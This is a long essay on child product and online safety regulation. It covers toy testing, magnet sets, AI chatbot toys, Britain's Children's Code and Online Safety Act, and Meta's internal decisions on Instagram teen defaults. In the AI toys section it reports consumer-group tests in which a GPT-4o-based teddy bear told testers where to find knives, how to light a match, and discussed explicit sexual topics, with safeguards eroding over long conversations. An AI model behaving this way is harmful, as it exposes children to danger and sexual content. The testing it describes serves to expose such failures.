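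The amendments excused businesses from some outside testing of a product if they made no more than 7,500 units of it and sold no more than $1 million of consumer products a year. Their toys still had to meet the safety limits and pass outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint and small parts. The CPSC later reviewed its testing rules and kept them unchanged, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Third-Party Testing and Certification of Children's Products Continued Without Change*.

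Congress could have avoided much of this trouble. It could have predicted the burden on small makers from the cost of a test, but the exemption came three years after the Act.

### Magnets sold to adults

Small rare-earth magnets are dangerous when a child swallows more than one, or one magnet and another metal object. The objects attract each other through the walls of the gut and trap tissue between them. This can cut off the tissue's blood supply, and children have died. The early symptoms resemble a stomach virus, so doctors may not recognise the danger at first.

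Manufacturers began putting small, powerful magnets in toys in the early 2000s. *Magnet ingestions in children presenting to US emergency departments, 2002-2011* (Abbas, Oliva-Hemker et al.) found that the rate of emergency visits for swallowed magnets rose more than eightfold over the decade. The toy safety standard ASTM F963 was revised to limit the size and strength of loose magnets. After 2010, the CPSC issued far fewer recalls of toys that broke those limits, and its *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) cites the drop as evidence that ASTM F963 worked.

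But the standard applied only to toys for children under 14. From about 2009, companies sold sets of loose magnetic balls as desk toys for older users. A common set contains 216 balls, each 5 mm across, and costs less than $20. Magnets of that size typically score 300 to 400 on the flux index, a measure of magnetic strength. The limit for children's toys is 50, so the companies could not legally have sold the same balls for children. Young children found the balls at home, and some teenagers used them to imitate tongue or lip piercings.

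In 2012 the CPSC persuaded most sellers of magnet sets to stop selling them and began writing a rule. The company behind Buckyballs, the best-known brand, dissolved that December while the agency was trying to force a recall. The final rule took effect in April 2015 and applied the toy limits to magnet sets regardless of the age on the box.

Zen Magnets, the only remaining importer, challenged the rule. It had put warnings and age restrictions on its products and controlled which shops could sell them, according to Justia's *Zen Magnets v. Consumer Product Safety Comm'n* (2016). On 22 November 2016 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, judging the agency's factual findings incomplete and poorly explained (Ebel, 2016).

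The main problem was the timing of the injury data. According to the legal research service Midpage, the agency used emergency visits from January 2009 to June 2012 to estimate that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year, worth $28.6 million. But sales and reported injuries dropped after the agency acted in 2012, which weakened its legal case because the older figures may have overstated the added benefit of a permanent rule. Courthouse News reporter Christophi wrote that one judge dissented, arguing that the evidence of rising injuries was enough.

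### What happened when the sets returned

The ruling created a natural experiment, an outside change in the rules that let researchers compare injuries before and after. If the restriction had made no difference, injuries should not have risen when the sets came back.

Two groups of researchers used the CPSC's sample of hospital emergency departments. One study, described by Boston Children's Hospital, found that visits rose from 2009 to 2012, fell until 2016, and then rose faster than before. The other, *Magnet Ingestions in Children Presenting to Emergency Departments in the United States* (2020), estimated that 23,756 children went to hospital with a suspected magnet ingestion between 2009 and 2019. Cases that involved several magnets made up a larger share after the sets returned, and about five times as many of those children needed more advanced care.

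Leah Middelberg and her co-authors counted 5,738 magnet cases in calls to poison centres from 2008 to October 2019, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Calls to Poison Centers about High-Powered Magnets Increased by 444%* (2021).

| Period | Position of magnet sets | Emergency visits | Average poison-centre cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2012 | On general sale from about 2009 | Rose | Starting level |
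| 2012 to 2016 or 2017 | Mostly off the market | Fell | 33% lower |
| 2017 or 2018 to 2019 | Back on sale | Rose faster than before | 444% higher than when off the market |

The two kinds of evidence agree on the direction of each change, which makes coincidence unlikely, but they are less reliable on its size. If the ruling had simply restored the old market, cases should have returned to roughly their old level, but they went far above it. Sellers had moved from shops to the internet, and there were many more of them. Poison centres count only the cases people report, so publicity may also have raised the count by making parents more likely to call.

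The emergency studies have other weaknesses. They share a database, so they are not independent, and one is based on 1,421 recorded visits. Hospital records often fail to identify the product, so some cases may involve fridge magnets. The 2020 emergency study counted 2017 as a year when the sets were back on sale, while Middelberg's team counted it as a year when they were off the market. Families also kept sets they had bought before 2012.

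A later study by Middelberg and others covered nearly 600 magnet injuries at 25 children's hospitals in the three years after the sets returned, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds High-Powered Magnets Lead to Hospitalizations and Life-Threatening Injuries* (2022). The study describes the injuries in more detail but has no earlier period for comparison. The CPSC estimates that emergency departments treated 26,600 magnet ingestions from 2010 to 2021 and knows of seven deaths, two of them outside the United States.

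The agency's second rule took effect on 21 October 2022. It covers loose magnets in products for entertainment, jewellery, mental stimulation or stress relief, regardless of the age on the label. Any such magnet small enough to be a choking hazard must have a flux index below 50. Products sold only for education, research or industry are exempt. In 2025 the court that had struck down the first rule rejected the industry's challenge to the second (Moritz, 2025).

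Children did not get a lasting rule on magnet sets until more than 13 years after 2009, although the danger was known from toys before most of the sets went on sale. Age labels and warnings, which relied on adults to keep hundreds of tiny balls away from children, did not prevent injuries from rising during the gap between rules from 2016 to 2022.

Enforcement is now the harder problem. In late 2018 researchers found 69 sellers of magnet sets on internet platforms. By 2020 only nine of them still sold the sets, but the agency had found 29 new sellers. Sellers abroad can disappear before a recall reaches them. *More kids are swallowing magnets, despite stricter safety rules* (Pakanati, 2025) reports that children continue to swallow magnets, but it is too early to tell how much the 2022 rule has helped.

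### Toys that hold conversations

An AI toy typically records a child's speech, sends it over the internet to a language model and plays back the reply. Some can remember what a child has told them, as Belsky (2026) notes in *When a toy becomes a friend*. The usual toy tests cover hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and toxic chemicals, so an AI toy could pass them all and still tell a four-year-old how to light a match.

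In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG published tests of several AI toys. The worst results came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The bear told testers where to find knives and matches and explained how to light a match. When they raised a sexual topic, it went into explicit detail and introduced other sexual topics. Safeguards often weakened as conversations went on, so a short test could have missed the problem.

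Within days, FoloToy withdrew its products from sale and announced a safety review, and OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its usage policies. By the end of the month, FoloToy was selling the bear again and said it had strengthened the safeguards.

OpenAI's action shows that a supplier can stop a product faster than a regulator can. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had published the problem, even though it did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT itself. PIRG had adults test a handful of toys, and they sometimes pushed the conversation towards dangerous subjects. The tests showed what the bear could say, but not how often children heard it or whether it harmed them.

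Testing an AI toy's conversation before sale is harder than testing a toy's paint. A laboratory can measure lead in a few samples and draw conclusions about the batch, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier can change the model after the toy has passed. A useful standard would require long conversations, repeated tests and new checks after major updates. These would add to the fixed costs that troubled small makers in 2009.

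In the United States, ASTM International could add such tests to F963, and they could become law after 180 days without a new act of Congress. It is less clear whether the CPSC could enforce them against purely emotional harm, because its main statute defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness.

The European Union's new toy safety regulation will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health from digital toys, as well as physical and chemical hazards. It came into force on 1 January 2026 but does not apply until 1 August 2030. Until then, toy makers must follow the older toy rules and more general laws, including the EU's ban on AI systems that exploit children's age in ways likely to cause significant harm.

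Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026, after the state Senate had approved the final version by 39 votes to none. The law temporarily bans making or selling in California any toy that includes a companion chatbot, from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). People harmed by a violation can sue.

The bill's supporters included paediatricians and consumer groups, while a retailers' association and a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, cites researchers who found that AI toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. The sponsor's fact sheet, Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), opens with the death of a 14-year-old who had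 used a companion chatbot that was not in a toy. There is still little evidence of harm from the toys themselves.

A ban avoids the problem of designing a test, and it prevents companies that wait from losing Californian sales to rivals that would have sold sooner. But it removes toys that might be safe or useful, and it may reduce the incentive to study how children use them, so the state could reach 2031 with little more evidence than it has now.

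The scope of the ban also depends on two definitions. A companion chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship over several interactions, so a manufacturer might argue that a toy with no memory is exempt. A toy is a product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. That age limit is two years above the one in the federal toy standard, but a company could still describe a talking bear as a gift for adults, as the magnet sellers did with their desk toys.

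## Britain's Children's Code and what platforms changed

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, applies to any online service that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the company is based abroad or built the service for adults. The US children's privacy law protects only children under 13 and mainly covers websites aimed at them. Social media companies have therefore been able to avoid it, much as magnet sellers escaped the limits on toys by selling their products to adults.

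### Fifteen standards for children's data

The Code is part of data protection law, so it covers how companies use children's personal information. It applies to harmful posts only where a company uses what it knows about a child to decide which posts to show. Wood's *Impact of regulation on children’s digital lives* (2024) traces the requirement for a code to an amendment to the bill that became the Data Protection Act 2018. Baroness Beeban Kidron, who chairs the campaign group 5Rights Foundation, sponsored the amendment. It came late, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had to develop the Code from first principles in 18 months, according to the ICO's *Children’s code evaluation* (2023).

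The table groups the 15 standards by subject.

| Subject | What companies should do |
|---|---|
| General approach | Put the child's best interests first; assess risks to children's data; adapt protections to users' ages |
| Settings | Make high privacy the default; keep location tracking off by default; keep profiling off by default |
| Use of data | Collect the minimum; avoid sharing it; never use it in ways known to harm children |
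| Design | Avoid nudging children to give up data or privacy; apply the Code to connected toys |
| Information and control | Explain policies in language children understand; follow the company's own published rules; show children when a parent is monitoring them; provide tools for reporting concerns and using data rights |

A company can set a less private default only if it can show a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. To decide who gets the protections, it can either establish users' ages, with more certainty where the risks are greater, or apply the standards to everyone. The second option avoids age checks but costs the company more if adults also share less and see less profitable advertisements.

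The Code came into force on 2 September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt. Since 2 September 2021, the ICO has taken it into account when judging whether a service complies with data protection law. The Code is not itself a law, but courts must also take it into account. Fines under the underlying law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (5Rights Foundation, *Raft of tech changes to protect children*). For Meta, 4% of 2021 revenue was about $4.7 billion.

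The transition year gave every competitor the same deadline, as the decoder law had done for television makers. But the ICO found that some companies delay major changes until they retire an old product, so a compliance deadline does not guarantee that they will update existing products immediately.

### What companies announced in 2021

Instagram's private default for new users under 16 was one of many changes that companies announced in the months before the deadline:

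- Instagram stopped unknown adults from sending direct messages to users under 18.
- Meta limited advertisers on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger to targeting under-18s by age, gender and location, and no longer by their interests.
- TikTok, which had made under-16s' accounts private by default in January, stopped sending notifications after 9pm to users aged 13 to 15 and after 10pm to those aged 16 and 17.
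- Google turned on its filter for explicit search results for under-18s, switched off their location history permanently and said it would stop targeting advertisements at them.
- YouTube, which Google owns, made teenagers' uploads private by default, about 16 years after the site opened. It also turned off autoplay, which starts another video when one ends.

Several of these changes also applied outside Britain. Google said its location change would apply worldwide, as Instagram's private default did. A TikTok executive told a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that the company had voluntarily adopted much of the Code in the United States. At the same hearing, an executive from Snap, the owner of Snapchat, said the company had complied in Britain and was looking at applying the Code elsewhere. In many other cases, Wood could not tell where a change applied because the company had not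 said.

### Two counts of the changes

Wood tried to measure the effect of regulation by counting the child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024. The team searched the companies' websites and news reports, and recorded each change's date, the type of risk it addressed and the type of protection. They counted each change separately, even if one press release covered several. Wood also wrote to 50 companies for information, but only eight replied.

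Meta announced 61 of the 128 changes. Of the total, 63 were protections "by default", which included age checks and limits on what a service recommends to teenagers as well as settings. Another 37 were tools that a child or parent had to use, 21 provided information, and 7 improved support such as reporting systems.

Companies made the most changes in 2021, when 25 of the 42 changes were defaults. They had introduced only 12 defaults in the previous four years, when they relied more on optional tools, and they added another 26 between 2022 and early 2024.

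Wood had overseen the Code's development as deputy information commissioner, so he had a stake in the result. 5Rights, whose chair had proposed the Code, funds the research centre that published the study. These ties don't invalidate the count, because the study lists every change with a link to its announcement, but they are a reason to be careful with its conclusions about what caused the changes.

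*UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, by Mootz and Blocker for the American research institute Children and Screens, counts 91 changes at six services (YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Google Search and Amazon's online shop) between May 2018 and September 2023. Five researchers reviewed company announcements of changes and counted only those that affected British users and brought a service closer to the Code. One change could fall into several categories, so the category totals add up to 129.

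The two totals differ mainly because the studies covered different services and dates. Both studies relied on company announcements, and Wood added a few changes from the American list, so the totals do not independently confirm each other. Mootz and Blocker describe their 91 changes as "catalyzed by the Code", but the earliest, an Instagram filter for bullying comments, dates from May 2018, about a year before the ICO published a draft. Another change lets people report spam in search results, which has little to do with children.

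### Whether the Code caused them

Companies rarely gave a law as their reason. Wood found only five references to legislation in the announcements, four to the EU's Digital Services Act and one to an EU directive on audiovisual media. None mentioned the Children's Code. Wood suggests that companies see little advantage in crediting a law, since this could encourage legislators to pass more.

The timing fits the Code well. Companies announced 21 of the 25 defaults of 2021 in the summer or early autumn, close to the September deadline. Frances Haugen's leaks about Instagram and the US Senate hearings that followed cannot explain what Meta and Google announced in July and August, because the first press reports based on the leaks appeared in mid-September.

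Other pressures came early enough to have contributed to the changes. In May 2021, 44 American attorneys general urged Facebook, as Meta was then called, to abandon its plan for a children's version of Instagram. The British government published a draft Online Safety Bill the same month, and the EU had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020. Neither study had a control group to separate these influences from the Code's, because every company counted had to follow the Code.

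The clearest geographical evidence comes from Poki, a much smaller company whose free gaming site has more than 60 million users worldwide. The site tracked children by default and shared their data with other companies. The campaign group 5Rights gave Poki evidence that this broke the Code. After eight months of discussions, Poki made high privacy the default, stopped tracking precise locations and replaced advertising based on users' profiles. It made these changes for all its British users, including adults, but not for users elsewhere. The most plausible explanation is that the Code applied in Britain and 5Rights was prepared to invoke it. However, 5Rights chose to publicise this case, so it may not be typical.

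Companies were more open about their motives with Parliament than in press releases. In September 2020 Theo Bertram of TikTok told a House of Commons committee that the Code was "already changing our business operations". A year later, Google wrote to another parliamentary committee that it had added protections for children and teenagers "to comply with" the Code. Bertram's statement is particularly useful because it came before most of the changes. But both companies were addressing legislators who were considering further regulation, so they had a reason to emphasise that they obeyed the existing rules.

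Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap supported the Code, but all four belong to NetChoice, the trade association that challenged a similar California law and obtained an injunction against it in 2023.

This evidence suggests that the Code influenced the timing and form of several protections, particularly those on private accounts, location and advertising, which closely match its standards. Mootz and Blocker acknowledge that the connection is weaker for reminders to take a break and other limits on screen time.

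The evidence is more direct for the period after April 2024, when the ICO adopted a new strategy for enforcing the Code on social media and video platforms. The ICO's *Children's code strategy* (2025) reports that eight platforms then changed their practices, affecting at least 747,000 British children. The ICO interviewed three platforms. Two confirmed that its work was wholly or partly responsible for changes they had made, and the third said the risk of enforcement had influenced a decision. The ICO was evaluating its own work, but interviews can reveal motives that a count of press releases cannot.

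### From defaults to parental controls

Wood's second study, published in May 2026, found 108 changes on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. It added games and AI chatbots to the social media services covered in the first study. Only five platforms answered the researchers' requests for information, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026). The two studies' totals are not comparable because the first covered four companies over about seven years.

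Among Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, optional tools, mostly parental controls, had replaced defaults as the largest category of change. Defaults remained the largest category among the other companies. 5Rights Foundation blames weak enforcement for the four companies' shift, and argues in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* that optional tools leave profitable but risky designs in place.

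Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests another possible reason: the four companies had already built many of the obvious defaults. A company that has made every teenager's account private cannot announce that change again. But this does not explain why so much of their later work was on parental controls, which few families use. Snap told the US Senate that 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18 had parental controls, or about 0.7%. TikTok refused to give a figure, citing commercial confidentiality.

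Wood also cites a *Washington Post* report, based on unnamed insiders, that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents involved had changed any settings. If both figures are right, parents had changed settings for fewer than 1% of Instagram's teenagers.

These tools cost companies little because few families use them. In the earlier two-period example, protection prevented $60 of harm per member and reduced revenue by $4 per member. If only 1% of families use an optional version, and those families resemble the rest, it prevents an average of 60 cents of harm per member and reduces revenue by 4 cents.

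Parental controls also depend on a parent with the time and skill to use them, and a child whose parents are absent or abusive may get no benefit or may be harmed. A review by Stoilova and colleagues, which Wood summarises, found that the controls sometimes helped, sometimes had adverse effects and sometimes did nothing. Parents valued them as part of a wider approach that included talking to their children, but the review found little support for relying on them alone. Close monitoring can also reduce a teenager's independence. Snap tries to limit this by showing parents whom their child has contacted but not the messages, and only if the child agrees.

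The shift towards tools shows why a count of changes does not measure safety. A parental control that 1% of families use counts as much as a private default that covers every new teenager, and a service that was private from its first day adds nothing. If a company launches a risky feature and later restricts it, the restriction is counted but the launch is not. Researchers also miss changes that companies never announce, and they usually cannot test whether the announced ones work.

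### The Online Safety Act's duties and fines

The Children's Code covers only personal data, so Parliament needed another law to deal with harmful content. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Services must assess the risks to children and prevent children from seeing pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also reduce the risks from other material, such as bullying and violent content. Sites that allow pornography need effective age checks.

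Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and publishes codes of practice. A company that follows the recommended measures counts as having met the corresponding legal duty. This gives companies certainty about what to build, but Posos Devrani argues that it also encourages them to do no more than the codes require. The second LSE study recommended removing this legal protection and requiring independent tests before risky features reach children, which would bring the regulation of online services closer to that of toys.

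Age checks have spread since the Act passed. The study found that 46 of the 70 platforms used at least one form of age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. The most common method was estimating age from a picture of the user's face, and another was matching the face to a photo ID. Many platforms cited the Act as their reason, which is much clearer evidence of cause than the 2021 announcements provide. Eleven platforms still relied only on users stating their own age, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026).

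Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but collecting the money has been difficult. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's online safety director Griffiths (2026) reported 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, for a combined £135,000, or about 2% of the total. Ofcom had concentrated at first on small, risky services, most of them abroad and without British assets to seize. It cannot ask a court to block a site just because the owner has not paid.

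An uncollected fine does little to make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, but enforcement can still change a service. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for lacking age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks. Later that month, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into a much larger provider, the owner of Pornhub.

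Ofcom has also sought promises from the largest platforms. In May 2026, Snap, Meta and the gaming company Roblox agreed to new measures against adults who groom children for sexual abuse, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures*. Snap said it would stop adult strangers from contacting children by default. The 5Rights Foundation's *Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety* reports that TikTok and YouTube made no significant commitments and said their feeds were already safe for children.

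### What has changed for children

In a survey by the charity Internet Matters, 68% of children said they had seen more safety measures on the platforms they used, but 52% had experienced at least one of the harms covered by the Act in the past year, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK's Protection of Children Code*. The foundation also cites figures showing that seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 still encountered harmful content, the same level as before July 2025.

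The unchanged figure is disappointing, but it does not prove that the Act has failed, because the number of children who ever see harmful content could stay the same while each child sees less of it. The surveys also cannot show what would have happened without the Act. A report for the UK government (2026) found little high-quality evidence on whether social media, smartphones and chatbots affect children's mental health, which makes the benefit of a safer design even harder to measure.

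Age limits remain easy to avoid, and a 12-year-old whose account gives an adult's date of birth does not get the protections meant for teenagers. Posos Devrani cites an Internet Matters survey in which almost half of children called age checks easy to bypass, and about a third said they had done so. More than a quarter of parents had let their child bypass one. In the ICO's earlier evaluation, half of parents said they helped their children get around age restrictions.

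### Objections about privacy and access

Under the Children's Code, companies should collect as little data as possible, but age checks can require users, including adults, to provide a photograph of their face or an identity document. Wood notes that some children, including refugees, have no official identity document, so a strict check could exclude people who are old enough to use the service. Broad filters can also block material that helps teenagers, such as advice about self-harm or eating disorders.

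These drawbacks are harder to justify if the checks are ineffective. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) concludes that the checks make restricted content harder, but far from impossible, to reach. Users can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) and appear to be in another country, or an adult can pass the check and hand the device to a child. Stricter limits on VPNs would create further problems. Amnesty International UK (2026) calls VPNs essential privacy tools and argues that they are only weakly linked to children avoiding social media restrictions.

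The government now plans to go further than either the Code or the Act. According to its *Fact sheet* (2026), children under 16 will lose access to social media services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube in spring 2027. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds will keep access, but livestreaming and contact with strangers will be off by default. Nine in ten parents who responded to the government's consultation supported a ban. The ban would protect children who stay off the services, but those who get past the age checks could end up with adult settings. Companies would also have less reason to design protections for an age group barred from their services.

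## Instagram: what Meta knew and when teenagers were protected

American lawsuits have made public many of the messages and reports Meta's staff wrote while debating Instagram's 2021 defaults. These documents show that Meta considered private accounts for teenagers in 2019 and twice in 2020, and estimated how many users it would lose.

### From the launch to Teen Accounts

The table lists Instagram's main changes alongside earlier evidence from inside Meta and the outside pressure at the time. Most of the dates come from *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta's defence of its record, and most of the internal evidence comes from Meta's opponents in court.

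| Date | Change | What Meta already knew | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Launch, with public profiles by default | No known evidence of harm | None known |
| March 2021 | Limits on messages from adults to teenagers who do not follow them | Executive's 2018 email about strangers messaging girls | Children's Code deadline in September |
| July 2021 | Private account preselected for new users under 16 | 2020 forecast of lost teenage users | Same deadline; attorneys general opposed to a children's Instagram |
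| December 2021 | Optional Take a Break reminder | 2018 report calling autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like" | Haugen's leak; Senate hearing the next day |
| 2023 | Prompts to take time away; optional daily limits | 2022 finding that 18.3% of teenagers showed signs of problematic use | Lawsuits by the states |
| April 2024 | Automatic blurring of explicit images in messages | Executives' emails on the problem in August 2018 | Lawsuits by the states |
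| September 2024 | Teen Accounts | 2022 finding that adults were still contacting teenagers | Lawsuits; Kids Online Safety Act in Congress |
| 2025 | Content settings inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over | 2023 finding that teenagers saw more harmful content than adults did | Trials due in early 2026 |

Instagram took particularly long to introduce the blurring of explicit images. *Instagram head pressed on lengthy delay to launch teen safety features* (Perez, 2026) describes lawyers questioning Adam Mosseri, who has run Instagram since 2018, about the nearly six years between the emails and the feature.

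### What Meta expected private accounts to cost

In autumn 2019, Meta interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles. Almost all thought younger users and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended this for all teenagers, according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*. Meta then asked its growth team, which worked on gaining and keeping users, to estimate the effect. The team thought the change would "likely smash engagement", and Meta put it off.

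In March 2020, researchers set out two options. Instagram could make every new teenager's account private, or it could encourage teenagers to choose a private account, which would put less engagement at risk. The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made accounts private by default. In April, Meta told the researchers that it would not create any new defaults. The districts' lawyers say that managers then asked for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The researchers wrote a note defending the existing settings, arguing in part that new users form positive connections with people they don't know.

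That August, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching the private default immediately. Only the growth team opposed it, forecasting that after five years 2.2% fewer teenagers would use Instagram each day. An employee called a loss of that size "HUGE". Meta did not launch the default because, according to a later internal message, "the growth impact was too high". *What Teen Accounts Show About Platform Design and Liability* (Ratcliff, 2026) cites a similar projection, that teenagers would spend 1.9% less time on the platform over five years. Meta revived the plan in March 2021 and launched a narrower version in July.

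The plaintiffs also cite an internal Meta estimate that private accounts would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. That is about 2 billion a year, or roughly 1,300 for each of the 1.5 million users whom Meta expected to lose. The comparison is crude because some of the messages were probably trivial and the growth forecasts may have been wrong. The lawyers also describe the yearly total as contact between adults and minors, although they first present the daily figure as unwanted interactions in general. Still, Meta had estimated both how many users it would lose and how many unwanted interactions it would prevent, and only the lost users would have appeared in its own results.

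Meta replies that it has put teenagers' safety ahead of growth for more than a decade. Its main example is its 2024 decision to make all teenagers' accounts private, which it says could hurt growth. This is a reasonable defence of that decision, but Meta had rejected much the same change in 2020 because of its effect on growth. In February 2026, senators from both parties asked Mark Zuckerberg to explain the delay (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz Lead Letter Demanding Answers From Meta*, 2026).

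### Gaps in the 2021 protections

An internal survey in July 2021 found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Meta introduced the private default that same month, so the survey is better evidence of the size of the problem than of whether the default worked, although the districts' lawyers present it as evidence that the new protections were failing.

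More damaging evidence dates from February 2022, when Meta discovered that adults were still sending half of the message requests that teenagers received, 11 months after it announced a block on such contact. The block did not cover senders whose age Meta could not predict, those who gave no age, or those outside the United States who claimed to be teenagers. One employee wrote that the company's age models were "totally blind" to adults who posed as minors.

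Instagram was also introducing some of these strangers to teenagers. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal document from June 2019 in which teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual abuse. According to the Tech Oversight Project, a 2022 audit found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day. In testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), Mosseri defended a policy of "proportional risk mitigation", under which Instagram tried to identify risky adults and remove them from its recommendations. The policy left other adults' recommendations intact, but it depended on Instagram correctly identifying the risky ones.

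Age-based protections also miss children who lie about their age. According to Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does 'very little'*, the states allege that Meta received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 between early 2019 and mid-2023 but disabled only a fraction of the accounts. Meta says it removes such users when it finds them.

### What the leaked research shows about harm

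The best-known finding in the documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 came from an internal slide about Instagram: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had body image problems. It added that the survey had asked about 12 problems, and that for all except body image, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

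Meta was right that the slide's wording exaggerated the finding. However, girls' reports that Instagram harmed or helped them don't prove that it did, because a girl cannot know how she would have felt without it. Even if Instagram benefits the average user, it may seriously harm some users, and safety features are meant to protect them.

Better evidence may come from an experiment that Meta began and then halted. People who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness, according to the Tech Oversight Project. The group says Meta blamed its decision to stop on harmful media coverage, while a Meta spokesman told Reuters that the study's method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up the apps, so some may have felt better because they expected to. The study also covered users in general, so its result may not apply to teenagers.

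Experts also disagree about the effect on teenagers as a whole. In New Mexico, a witness for the state estimated that 21% of the children aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The estimate was based on a state survey and published studies and covered all platforms. Meta cites a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine as showing no population-level effect on teenagers' mental health, but the report concluded only that existing research did not support the claim that social media had caused such an effect. Meta also notes that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with major depression fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, although social media use did not fall. Recovery from the pandemic could explain part of the decline in depression.

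The case for private accounts does not depend on settling this dispute, because an unwanted sexual message is harmful whether or not it leads to depression. The argument here is about how to measure teenagers' exposure to unwanted sexual content. According to Tech Digest, when a court filing revealed that about one in five teenagers said they had seen unwanted nudity on Instagram, a Meta spokesman objected that the figure came from users' answers and not from a review of posts. Surveys can include mistaken or exaggerated answers. But according to an expert witness in New Mexico, Meta's published reports on harmful content can understate the problem, because they measure only what the company detects.

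The leak also changed how Meta handled research. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports Mosseri's testimony that Instagram moved sensitive research on teenagers to a single team and let fewer employees see it. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* reports that in 2023 a company lawyer told staff to remove some statistics from a presentation to Mosseri. One of them showed that the audience for content on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders was disproportionately young. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that the instruction surprised him, but that he could still give leaders the data orally and that linked reports still contained it. Mosseri said he had not known about the instruction. Whatever the lawyer's purpose, removing statistics from presentations makes it harder to establish when executives learned of a harm.

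### Tests of whether the features worked

Take a Break shows how a company can describe an unpopular feature as a success. The day before Mosseri testified to the Senate in December 2021, Meta published a blog post in which he said that more than 90% of teenagers who turned on the reminders kept them on, SBS reports. Only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature, according to an internal document reported in Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed this figure.

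Mosseri told the court that most teenagers did not want the reminders. Fogu acknowledged that Instagram had known fewer people would use them if they were optional. Meta turned them on by default for Teen Accounts in September 2024, and Mosseri argued that this made the earlier figure irrelevant. However, a former Meta data scientist told the court that the reminder was "easy to dismiss", and that at first only 0.165% of teenagers chose to take a ten-minute break.

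In September 2025 a group that included the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a study of Instagram's safety tools. Béjar tested the tools in March with accounts set up as teenagers'. According to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that helped produce the study, he checked the results in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. The Gander reports that they tested 47 tools. They rated 64% ineffective or discontinued, and Fairplay (2025) says that only 17%, or eight tools, worked as Meta described. The San Antonio Observer also gives eight but says the review covered 53 features.

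Meta called the study "misleading, dangerously speculative", Huamani and Ortutay report. Meta says that teenagers in the new accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night, but it gave no figures for these improvements in its public defence. Both sides could be right, because a filter that researchers can get around may still reduce the number of bad messages, and test accounts cannot show how often real teenagers run into its flaws. The study covered the design of the tools, not Instagram's moderation of content, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. Whistleblowers and bereaved parents' groups campaigning for stricter laws helped write the study, so its results and Meta's both need independent checking.

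A newer NYU audit covered 86 features on four platforms between December 2025 and June 2026. The researchers checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, according to their account for the Social Science Research Council. They used accounts with children's birthdates and adult accounts that tried to get around the limits on contacting minors. They counted nine features as missing because they could not trigger them, Egypt Independent reports. Fifty-one of the 86 features failed, according to NYU Tandon's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*. The rates below come from i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*.

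| Platform | Share of tested features that failed |
|---|---|
| Snapchat | 73% |
| Instagram | 66% |
| YouTube | 55% |
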